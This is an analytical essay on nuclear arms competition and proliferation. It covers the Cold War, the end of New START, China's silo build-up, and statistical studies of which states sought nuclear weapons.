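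Moscow studied and funded new weapons, but Soviet scientists argued that cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and extra warheads, could defeat a space-based shield. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) finds that Reagan's programme did little to change what the Soviet Union built. Fear of the shield still helped prevent an agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate large parts of their arsenals, but failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the American programme to the laboratory. A few months later Sakharov, just back from internal exile, called the shield a "Maginot line in space" and advised against making arms cuts conditional on limiting it. Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries agreed in December 1987 to destroy them all.

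The number of nuclear warheads worldwide, including retired ones, peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. Kristensen and colleagues put the total at 12,187 in early 2026 and note that most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, although officials tend to credit recent agreements.

Treaties only partly caused the reductions of the early 1990s. The American stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to 11,500 in 1993, but the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, did not take effect until December 1994. Many of the cuts before then were in short-range weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of these, and Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, without a treaty or inspections. Short-range weapons had lost much of their purpose when the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe collapsed. Moscow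 was also running out of money and worried about keeping its warheads secure.

Each country could still have destroyed the other, but leaders had become less afraid because they had changed their minds about what the other side wanted. That supports a link between fear and vertical proliferation, although the effect of reduced fear is hard to separate from that of the Soviet economic collapse.

### Missile defence without a treaty

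In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, because he wanted to defend against attacks by smaller states such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002, which helped lead Russia to abandon START II the next day. START II, signed in 1993, was the best attempt to limit missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). It would have banned those based on land, but it had never come into force.

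The United States eventually deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. Russia has about 1,800 deployed strategic warheads, so the interceptors could not stop a Russian attack and would struggle to stop even a much smaller retaliatory strike. Russian leaders have worried more about what defences the United States might build later. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-held conviction in Moscow that American missile defence is a real future risk to Russia's ability to retaliate. It also lists other motives for Russian modernisation, including parity with the United States, prestige and the need to compensate for weak conventional forces.

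In 2018 Putin presented several unusual weapons as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. One is Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could in theory fly around defences. After several catastrophic failures, Russia said it flew 14,000 kilometres in a test in October 2025. Another is Sarmat, a heavy ICBM that is more than eight years behind schedule and had a successful test in May 2026. Yet the Russian stockpile is far smaller than it was in 2002. Missile defence seems to have influenced what kinds of weapons Russia built more than how many.

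Golden Dome, a plan President Trump launched in 2025, is much more ambitious. It would include interceptors in space, and Trump put its cost at $175 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* argues that such a space-based shield is "fundamentally incompatible" with accepting mutual vulnerability. The shield may never work well enough to protect the United States from Russian missiles, but Russian planners can't be sure it will fail, and they have to decide now what to build for the 2040s.

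### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, took effect in 2011. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have no more than 800 launchers in total. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on the two countries' strategic weapons for the first time since 1972.

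In September 2025, Putin offered to respect New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty expired he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, writes that Washington never formally replied to the offer, but Kristensen and colleagues report that a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, rejected it and described New START as a bad deal.

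Opponents of an extension argued that Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty. In a passage reproduced in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), the administration's supporters say that an extension would have bound only the United States, when it could soon face two nuclear peers because China is also building up its forces. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, drew the opposite conclusion from the Chinese build-up. She told the Senate that it would be bad for the United States to have to deal with China while Russia was also quickly adding warheads.

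Both countries could expand their deployed arsenals quickly. Each of the 400 deployed American ICBMs carries one warhead, but about half could carry three. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months and load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the US Air Force is ready, if ordered, to add warheads to its missiles and restore the nuclear role of its entire B-52 fleet.

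So far the two governments have mostly avoided firm commitments. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said in February that Russia would hold its forces steady as long as the United States did. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Yeaw, asked about an informal understanding not to add warheads, said he knew of none. Lavrov's conditional restraint is what a state would choose in a stag hunt. But without inspections or data exchanges, each side will find it harder to tell whether the other is holding its forces steady.

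Washington and Moscow have failed to replace New START, but neither seems to have been in much of a hurry to build new weapons. Sentinel, the planned American ICBM, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, and the old Minuteman will stay in service until at least 2050. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) describes the major nuclear powers as "racing to improve" their arsenals, but the evidence that they are putting speed first because of a rival is weaker.

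Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Lewis proposes that each country simply pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two do. The last figures the United States and Russia exchanged, from September 2022, were 659 and 540 respectively. Compliance could be checked reasonably well by satellite, and no country would have to dismantle anything. But, as in 1972, limiting launchers would not limit the number of warheads.

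### Did a secure second strike remove the reason to race?

For most of this period, each side could have destroyed the other's cities even after absorbing an attack. Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that when neither side can protect itself, having more weapons than the rival brings no useful superiority. A state can then be secure without making its rival insecure, so the security dilemma should ease. He attributed the continued competition largely to leaders and planners who still thought about nuclear weapons as if they were conventional ones.

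"What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" Kissinger asked at a press conference in Moscow in July 1974. "What do you do with it?" Yet his government was building more accurate missiles with more warheads. Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders of the 1970s did not trust the nuclear stalemate to last and looked for advantages within it. They used arms control for this purpose too, since limits on launchers restrained the Soviet Union where it was strong and moved the competition to accuracy and electronics, where the United States was ahead. On this reading, the decision to limit missile defences but not MIRVs was partly an attempt to gain an advantage, and not just a failure to negotiate further limits.

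*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) adds evidence that the US Navy often tracked Soviet missile submarines and that American intelligence made considerable progress in locating mobile missiles. Soviet leaders had some idea of this weakness. In 1981 they ordered their spies to watch for signs of a surprise attack, and by the mid-1980s they had a system called Perimeter to help pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. The Soviet Union had nearly 40,000 warheads by then. Its leaders feared that too few would survive an attack and that no one would be able to order their use, and building more warheads would have done little to solve these problems.

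Lieber and Press went furthest. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modelled an American surprise attack on Russia's run-down forces and found that it had a good chance of destroying every long-range weapon. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) estimated that an American submarine missile's warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017. Firing two of these warheads at each of 1,000 silos would have left about 830 silos intact in 1985 and 40 in 2017, if each warhead's chances were independent (own calculation). *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) concludes that states keep competing because a secure second strike is hard to get and can be lost.

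But 40 surviving missiles could still destroy dozens of cities. A president ordering a first strike would have to trust that the model was right, that every submarine was where the navy thought it was, and that Russia would not launch on warning. No American president attempted one, even when the United States came closest to being able to. Jervis therefore seems right that a second strike need not be certain to deter an attack. His critics better explain what governments bought, because leaders who want to be nearly certain that they can retaliate will respond to even small improvements in a rival's accuracy or detection. Kristensen and Korda suggest that keeping a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason why nuclear-armed states modernise today.

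If so, secure arsenals reduced the fear of a decisive advantage but did not remove it. A state that fell behind in one technology could still retaliate with the weapons it had, so it was safer to wait. Whether governments did wait depended on what they wanted besides deterrence.

The dispute is now part of American policy. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". The Arms Control Association describes press reports that a strategy review under Colby would put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces, which could weaken the case for a larger arsenal. Supporters of a larger force objected that the United States needs superiority for its threats to be credible. The same administration is pursuing the Golden Dome missile shield, and Russian planners will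 probably prepare for it rather than rely on Colby's speech.

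## China's small arsenal and its expansion, 1964–2026

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964. For the next fifty years, an enemy might have destroyed its arsenal in a first strike, yet China did not try to match the much stronger nuclear powers it faced. Since 2019 it has more than doubled its stockpile and built hundreds of missile silos. The same party has governed throughout, so differences between political systems cannot explain the change, though China's much greater wealth might.

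### Two stronger enemies

China's leaders decided in 1955 to build a bomb because they felt they had faced nuclear threats in the Korean War and over Taiwan, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. Mao Zedong had written in 1950 that China had no atomic bombs and, if the United States used its own, could "only allow it to strike". He also feared blackmail, and told officials in 1956 that China could not do without the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied" (Fravel and Medeiros 2010, *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*).

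China's leaders had reason to fear an attack on their nuclear programme. American officials considered one in 1963 and 1964, before China had produced a weapon. The Soviet Union, once China's ally, threatened its nuclear sites in the summer of 1969, after the two countries fought on their border.

The Chinese force grew slowly all the same:

| Year | Estimated Chinese warheads |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 75, plus tens of bombs for aircraft |
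| 1985 | Up to 151 |
| 2006 | 200 |
| 2019 | 290 |
| 2026 | 620 |

The first two figures are from Fravel and Medeiros, the third from the Federation of American Scientists, the fourth from Zhang and the last from Kristensen and Korda. Outsiders have never known the true numbers. Fravel and Medeiros estimated that China had only about 120 warheads in 2010, and the Pentagon's estimate was still in the low 200s in 2020. On any of these estimates, China had far fewer warheads than either superpower. In the mid-1980s the United States had about 150 times as many as China, and the Soviet Union about 260 times as many (own calculations).

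China's weapons were also easy to destroy. Crews kept most of the early missiles in caves and had to roll them out, raise them and fill them with liquid fuel before launch. The DF-5, the first Chinese missile that could reach Washington, entered service in the early 1980s in fixed silos, and China reportedly had only four of them a decade later. China's one missile submarine never went on patrol. The country had no early-warning system, and its bombers could reach only Japan and the Russian Far East.

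### Why the arsenal stayed small

Chinese leaders said repeatedly that a few weapons were enough. "To have a few is just fine," Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow soon after the first test. Deng Xiaoping told Chile's foreign minister in 1978 that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack. In 1983 he told Canada's prime minister that anyone who wanted to destroy China would "suffer some retaliation". Fravel and Medeiros call this assured retaliation. Neither Mao nor Deng seems to have worked out how many weapons would survive an attack, or how much damage would deter one.

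Jeffrey Lewis had similarly argued in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007) that Chinese leaders thought deterrence was easy to achieve with a small force. Fravel and Medeiros object that he inferred this belief from the size of the force. If so, the belief can't also explain the size. Their evidence is better because it comes from speeches, memoirs and official chronologies, though they warn that such sources are scarce. A leader who cannot afford many weapons also has a reason to say that a few are enough. In 1975 Deng told missile officials, "We are unable to do too much, but to have it is useful."

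Technical weakness explains much of the early delay. In 1965 the leadership approved a plan to develop four types of missile in eight years. The last, the DF-5, took about twice as long as planned. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval from 1966 to 1976, made the delays worse, and by 1969 the army's main research academy had lost 70% of its authorised staff. The Second Artillery, the branch that operated the missiles, had no research office at its headquarters until 1978 and wrote its first guide to nuclear operations only in the mid-1980s. Secrecy was so strict that many of its officers could not tell their families what they worked on.

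This upheaval may also have kept the arsenal small by limiting who could push for more weapons. American requirements grew partly because planners kept finding Soviet weapons to target. In China, weapons scientists turned Mao's and Deng's general remarks into procurement plans, and officers had little say. There was no strong military lobby to argue that China needed more weapons, and nobody could openly question the leaders' view that it didn't.

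Zhang reports that China stopped building warheads, as Deng had said it would, when its leaders judged that it could strike back at Soviet cities. Neither poverty nor a lack of nuclear material explains why the arsenal stayed small after the 1980s. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, but *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it still had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons in 2023, potentially enough for about 1,000 warheads. For some thirty years, then, China probably had material for at least three times as many warheads as it built.

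After the border clashes of 1969, China treated the Soviet Union as its main enemy and improved relations with the United States, which by the 1980s was what Zhang calls a "quasi-ally". China had almost no ability to retaliate against American cities in that decade, but this didn't much trouble its leaders. Their restraint towards the United States then is therefore poor evidence that a frightened state can hold back from an arms race.

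China's restraint towards the Soviet Union is much better evidence. China rushed the warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before testing it properly, but it did not follow this with a large build-up, even though it faced an enemy with thousands of warheads and a huge army on its border. It relied on a small deterrent and better relations with Washington.

### The new silos and the rising estimates

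Relations with the United States worsened after the Cold War, especially over Taiwan, and China began to replace its most vulnerable missiles. In 2006 it introduced the DF-31, a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile on a mobile launcher. Most scholars expected this gradual improvement to continue. The Belfer Center brief *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, based on research published in 2015, predicted that China would "modestly expand" its force but was unlikely to increase it dramatically.

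In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for the older DF-5 missile, which had 18. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and amount to about three-quarters of the American intercontinental missile force.

The Pentagon's estimates rose quickly. In 2021 it forecast that China could have 700 warheads by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030, and its later annual reports gave these figures:

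| Report | Chinese warheads | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 |

SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, describes a similar rise. It estimated that China had 600 warheads in January 2025, up 20% in a year (Breaking Defense, 2025). Kristensen and Korda put the figure at about 620 for January 2026.

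Growth has therefore slowed, at least for now. To pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, China would have to add 76 to 95 a year, compared with about 20 in the latest year (own calculation). Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon made its forecast by simply extending the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. American intelligence has also overestimated China's arsenal before, forecasting in 1984 that it could have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

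Even the current number of Chinese warheads is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of these silos, but commercial satellite images haven't shown widespread loading. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly.

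The Chinese government has barely acknowledged the silo fields. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeated that China keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires and "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". China has never defined either the minimum or an arms race. It isn't close to overtaking the United States, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the current American stockpile. Still, it built the silo fields very quickly and has shown little interest in limits. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) reports that Chinese officials want the two countries to stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. China is at least partly racing, in the sense that it is putting speed ahead of agreement.

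### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that China has always shaped its nuclear force to deal with its main adversary. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as that adversary, and the force it had built against the Soviet Union no longer seemed good enough. Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force. Zhang thinks Beijing mainly feared that American weapons could destroy most Chinese missiles on the ground and that missile defences could stop the rest.

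A small force is especially vulnerable to a first strike combined with missile defense. Suppose China had 100 warheads that could reach the United States and an attack destroyed 90% of them. Ten would be left against 44 American interceptors. If China had 600, the same attack would leave 60 (own calculations).

The new silos could help protect China's missiles even if many are empty, because an attacker that didn't know which ones were empty would have to target them all. At two warheads per silo, the 18 old DF-5 silos would have required 36 warheads. The three new fields would require another 640, about two-fifths of the deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States (own calculations).

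The fields' location also fits this explanation. Kristensen and colleagues note that they lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other intercontinental missile bases, out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. Chinese strategists increasingly worry about such weapons because the United States might be more willing to attack nuclear forces if it could do so without using nuclear weapons.

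Silos are an odd choice for a country that only wants its missiles to survive an attack, because satellites can find them easily. They make more sense if China can launch before incoming warheads arrive. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to do this, with satellites that can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Yet China still seems to store nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, which suggests that its leaders don't expect a surprise attack in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda estimate that at most 34 warheads were deployed in January 2026.

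They may be more afraid of a limited attack during a war. Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, find that Chinese fears of limited American nuclear use have grown as the regional conventional balance has shifted and the United States has developed less powerful nuclear weapons. They call the security dilemma "entangled" because conventional and nuclear forces both contribute to it. Chinese officers may fear that the United States would use a small warhead, even if American officers see it as a way to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

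### Leverage, status and Taiwan

Tong Zhao, a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives more weight to politics. Zhao's *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020) warned that unaddressed Chinese concerns about missile defence would probably lead to more intensive modernisation. More recently, Zhao has written that the build-up came largely from a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao thinks the broader aim is to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance".

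This is still a fear of a stronger rival, and it resembles Mao's worry about bullying, but it changes when China might stop building. A state that wants to be sure it can retaliate can stop once enough of its missiles would survive an attack, whereas one that wants the United States to respect it may keep building until American behaviour changes. Prestige could have a similar effect, since a leader who wants a "world-class" military may want an arsenal to match.

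A larger arsenal could also help China in a war over Taiwan by making American leaders less willing to threaten nuclear use, which would let China fight a conventional war with less fear of escalation. Kakihara (2026) lists this "nuclear shield" among the main explanations for the build-up. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) judges that a stronger nuclear force gives China more freedom of action in a Taiwan conflict. It also finds that China still appears to follow its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, though its leaders would probably consider abandoning it in some circumstances.

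The DF-26 missile fits the Taiwan explanation better than the silos do. It can carry conventional or nuclear warheads about 4,000 kilometres, which puts American bases on Guam within range but not the American mainland. The Pentagon counts 300 launchers, up from 18 in 2018, and thinks the missile would suit a low-yield nuclear warhead. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has assigned perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to it. China doesn't need such a missile to threaten American cities. It might want one to threaten American forces during an invasion, but it might equally want one to answer a small American nuclear strike without starting an all-out nuclear war, and we can't tell which from the missile's capabilities alone.

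### What had changed since 1969

Doubt about whether its arsenal would survive an attack cannot fully explain China's build-up, because the force was much more vulnerable in 1970 than in 2019. In 1970 China relied on a handful of slow, liquid-fuelled missiles, even though the Soviet Union was threatening to attack. If vulnerability always caused a large build-up, China would have begun one then.

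Several changes may explain why the expansion came later. China could now pay for hundreds of silos and the missiles to fill them, and it had officers trained to study whether its weapons would survive. Hiding a few missiles in caves had also become less reliable as American sensors and accuracy improved. But China was already much richer by 2010, when its arsenal was still small, and the United States had left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Neither wealth nor missile defence alone explains a decision made around 2015. Zhang's account fits the date better because it adds a change in what Beijing thought Washington wanted. But Xi came to power in 2012, so his ambitions fit the date about as well.

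Before the build-up began, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) wrote in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American advances could create strong pressure on China to expand its forces so that enough would survive an attack. This makes it less likely that analysts invented the explanation afterwards to account for the silos. Cunningham and Fravel were right about the pressure but underestimated the expansion, expecting only modest growth.

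There is little direct evidence of why China's leaders expanded the arsenal. Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, states that policymakers and scholars outside China do not know why it is modernising its arsenal so quickly. Chinese military writings show that strategists worry about whether the country's nuclear forces would survive an attack, but Zhao believes that many top officials and experts in China do not know the government's nuclear strategy either. Their writings may therefore be a poor guide to what persuaded Xi. Fear for the retaliatory force was probably one important cause of the build-up, but the evidence is too weak to say that China would have kept its arsenal small without it.

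American weapons decisions could provide a better test. Zhang expects the size of the build-up to depend heavily on the missile defences and precision weapons that Washington builds. If the United States limited them and China kept adding warheads at the old pace, Zhao's political explanation would look stronger. The slower growth in 2025 doesn't show which explanation is right, because it coincided with both the launch of the Golden Dome missile shield and Xi's purge of the generals who ran the missile force.

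## How many states sought nuclear weapons, and what predicts it

Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and China are a poor sample of the world's states. Three of the four built nuclear weapons, but most states never tried, including several that had a dangerous enemy and enough money and scientists to build them. A test of whether fear of a rival leads states to build nuclear weapons has to include the states that never tried.

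### The bombs that forecasters expected

The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox judged in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a nuclear bomb since 1957 and was hostile to having one. Canada was therefore probably already an exception when Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. France had just become the fourth country to test one.

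Most experts agreed with Healey. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed six decades of forecasts and found that the great majority of those from 1949 to 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told President Kennedy in a memorandum that eight new states might have nuclear weapons within ten years, with more to follow as the cost fell by 50 to 80 percent. He rated China's desire for a bomb as high and most of the others' as low or unclear. Kennedy left out this distinction in March, when he warned publicly that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

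This table sets four of the forecasts in Yusuf's survey against what happened (own tally):

| Forecast | States named | Those that built nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960: able to build within five years | 12 | China, France, India |
| McNamara, 1963: might build within ten years | 8 | China, India, Israel, South Africa |
| Beaton, 1966: might build between 1975 and 1985 | 8 | Pakistan, South Africa |
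| CIA, 1975: had the potential and the incentives | 10 | Pakistan, South Africa |

McNamara's list looks best, but of the countries on it, only China and Israel had weapons by his deadline. None of the four lists included North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006.

Some forecasters expected a chain reaction, in which one state's bomb would push its enemies to build their own. This is close to the claim that fear of a rival is enough to make a state build the bomb. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five possible chains covering 22 states. One ran from India through Pakistan and Iran to the Arab states and Israel, and another linked Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. India had already tested a device by then, and Israel had secretly built weapons. Of the other 20 states, only Pakistan later built nuclear weapons (own tally), although several more started programmes.

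Yusuf thinks the early forecasters went wrong by focusing mainly on technology and paying too little attention to what governments wanted. The National Planning Association, for example, ranked countries by technical and industrial indicators. American intelligence did better in 1966, when it named India as the only state in a position to acquire nuclear weapons over the next several years.

Having a civilian nuclear industry predicts the pursuit of weapons less well than it might seem. The Belfer Center reports that only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began to pursue weapons. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), explains that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and a country that depends on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

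Miller adds that these obstacles exist largely because people expected reactors to spread the bomb and took precautions. He suspects that fears of a chain reaction of proliferation were also partly self-defeating, because they prompted precautions too. If so, some states may have felt pressure to build but met resistance from governments that believed Kennedy's forecast, so the forecast's failure doesn't show that states felt little pressure.

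### What the totals count

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa began dismantling its six weapons in 1989, so nine states have them now.

The number of states that tried to acquire nuclear weapons is less certain, because programmes are secret and often begin gradually, and a government may fund a research reactor before deciding what it is for. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Another published summary of the paper gives 16 launches.

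The date assigned to a country's bomb can change the apparent effect of a rival's weapons. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not make usable weapons until the late 1980s. Jo and Gartzke, in the codebook for their 2007 study *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, therefore treat possessing nuclear weapons as a separate stage from running a programme to develop them. India had one nuclear-armed rival, China, at the time of its first explosion, but by the later date Pakistan was at or near the threshold as well. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that scholars rarely check whether their findings hold when the dates are changed.

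Coding also affects how often states appear to have given up nuclear weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and surrendered them in return for economic and security assistance. Bleek's ten nuclear states do not include them. Adding them would raise the number of nuclear states from ten to 13 and the number that disarmed from one to four.

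A larger choice is which states to compare the builders with (own calculations):

| Group | Number of states | Built nuclear weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the United Nations today | 193 | 10 | 5% |
| Able to build within five years, according to the 1960 study | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Explored a programme | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Launched a programme | 17 | 10 | 59% |

The first row includes many states that had no serious enemy or could never have afforded a bomb, so it makes restraint look easy. The last two rows leave out any frightened government that chose other protection before exploring a nuclear programme, which makes restraint look rare. The best comparison group for a claim about fear would be states that had both the means to build a bomb and an enemy they seriously feared.

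There is no undisputed list of the states that sought nuclear weapons. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, warns that journalists, diplomats and scholars have exaggerated how many states could build a weapon quickly. Fear is even harder to measure. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, count a state's adversaries as the countries it perceived as direct threats that could warrant nuclear weapons. The definition is sensible, but evidence of those perceptions is easiest to find in the records of states that started programmes.

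NATO is roughly the right group, because all 15 of its members in 1960 faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. The United States, Britain and France built nuclear weapons, and the other 12 never did. Iceland and Luxembourg could hardly have built any, but Belgium, Canada, Italy and West Germany were on the 1960 list of states that could do so within five years. Having a nuclear-armed enemy was clearly not enough to make a state build nuclear weapons. But the United States had also promised to defend those states, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would have done alone.

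### What the statistical studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, tried to separate such influences by comparing many states over many years. They divided the path to the bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models, which estimate how likely a state is to take a step in a given year if it has not taken it yet. States were more likely to move towards a bomb if they faced a more threatening environment, lacked a great power's security guarantee, were richer, or traded little with the rest of the world.

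Jo and Gartzke found that security concerns help to explain both which states start nuclear weapons programmes and which end up with weapons. Technical capability also helps to explain starting a programme, while economic capacity and domestic politics help to explain acquiring weapons.

The finding about alliances has held up fairly well. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a 2014 collection of statistical studies, report that security guarantees reduce a state's incentive to build its own weapons. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because great powers don't give guarantees at random. They often protect the states in most danger, which would make guarantees look less effective than they are, but they may also withdraw protection from an ally that insists on a bomb, which would bias the estimate the other way.

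The evidence that one state's bomb causes another's is weaker than the evidence about threats in general. Bleek's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation?*, is subtitled "Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall". There are few cases, and nuclear-armed rivals often have large conventional armies too, so the effect of the bomb itself is hard to isolate. India's neighbours, for example, would have had reason to worry about India even without its 1974 test.

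These studies also address the question of racing only indirectly. Their measures of threat mostly record rivalries and military disputes, so they don't distinguish a government that feared domination from one that feared losing a border province. A programme counts once it starts, whether the government gave it unlimited money or neglected it for 20 years. The regressions support the claim that danger makes states more likely to seek nuclear weapons, but they can't establish that fear of a decisive advantage makes states hurry.

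Even if a dangerous rival makes a state much more likely to launch a nuclear weapons programme, most threatened states will not launch one in any given decade. If an average of 140 states existed over the past 75 years and 17 launched programmes, a state had about a 0.16% chance of launching one in a typical year. If a dangerous rival tripled that chance, it would be about 0.5% a year, or 5% over ten years (own calculations).

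Rarity also makes proliferation hard to predict. Someone who forecast every year that no state would launch a programme would be right about more than 99% of states but would miss every launch. In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 proposed causes of proliferation. He reran the regressions with many combinations of other variables to see which results held, and also fitted models to part of the data and tried to predict the rest. Only a minority of the 31 strongly explained the pattern of proliferation, and even fewer improved the predictions. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, Solingen welcomed Bell's article and agreed that the field had the problems he described.

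Bell's result is stronger evidence against confident forecasts than against the idea that threats matter, because with so few programmes a real cause can easily fail a demanding test. The causes may also have changed over time, though Kaplow points out in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) that most studies treat them as constant throughout the nuclear age. A state that wanted a bomb in 1950 did not face the international inspectors and non-proliferation treaty that such a state usually faced in 2000, so a model that averages the two periods may describe neither accurately. Kaplow's wider work finds that both the motives for seeking weapons and the ways of developing them have changed.

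### Threats, protection and the danger of being attacked first

Scott Sagan's three models, which attribute nuclear programmes to security, domestic politics and norms, explain different parts of this record. The security model neatly explains the states that did build weapons. On its account, the Soviet Union responded to the United States, China to both, India to China and Pakistan to India. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), Sagan objected that it is too easy to start from a bomb and work back to the threat that must have caused it, because almost every state has some threat to point to. The model explains less well why other states did not build weapons, such as Japan, which had two nuclear-armed neighbours by 1964.

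Monteiro and Debs also treat security as central, but add that a state must survive long enough to finish its bomb. A rival that sees a programme under way can attack before there is a bomb to retaliate with. It is more likely to do so if it expects to lose little in the war, so a weak state with no powerful ally has the least chance of completing a bomb, even though it has the strongest reason to want one. Robert Powell, in advance praise for their book *Nuclear Politics*, wrote that weak states without cover from a great power "historically never have" developed nuclear weapons.

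Strong states can deter such an attack by themselves. A weaker state can sometimes build nuclear weapons if an ally protects it, and Monteiro and Debs expect it to want them when the ally's promise doesn't cover every threat it fears. The ally can then stop it by making the promise more reliable or by threatening to withdraw it. North Korea had a defence treaty with China and artillery that could hit Seoul, so it is less of an exception to the rule about weak states than it looks.

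If this theory is right, greater danger makes a government want nuclear weapons more, but it may also mean that the enemy is strong enough to destroy the programme. A regression that estimates one average effect of threat would combine these opposing effects, which may partly explain why the statistical results are so fragile. Fear would then make racing more likely only for states that have time to finish a weapon. Israel, for example, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 before either country had built one.

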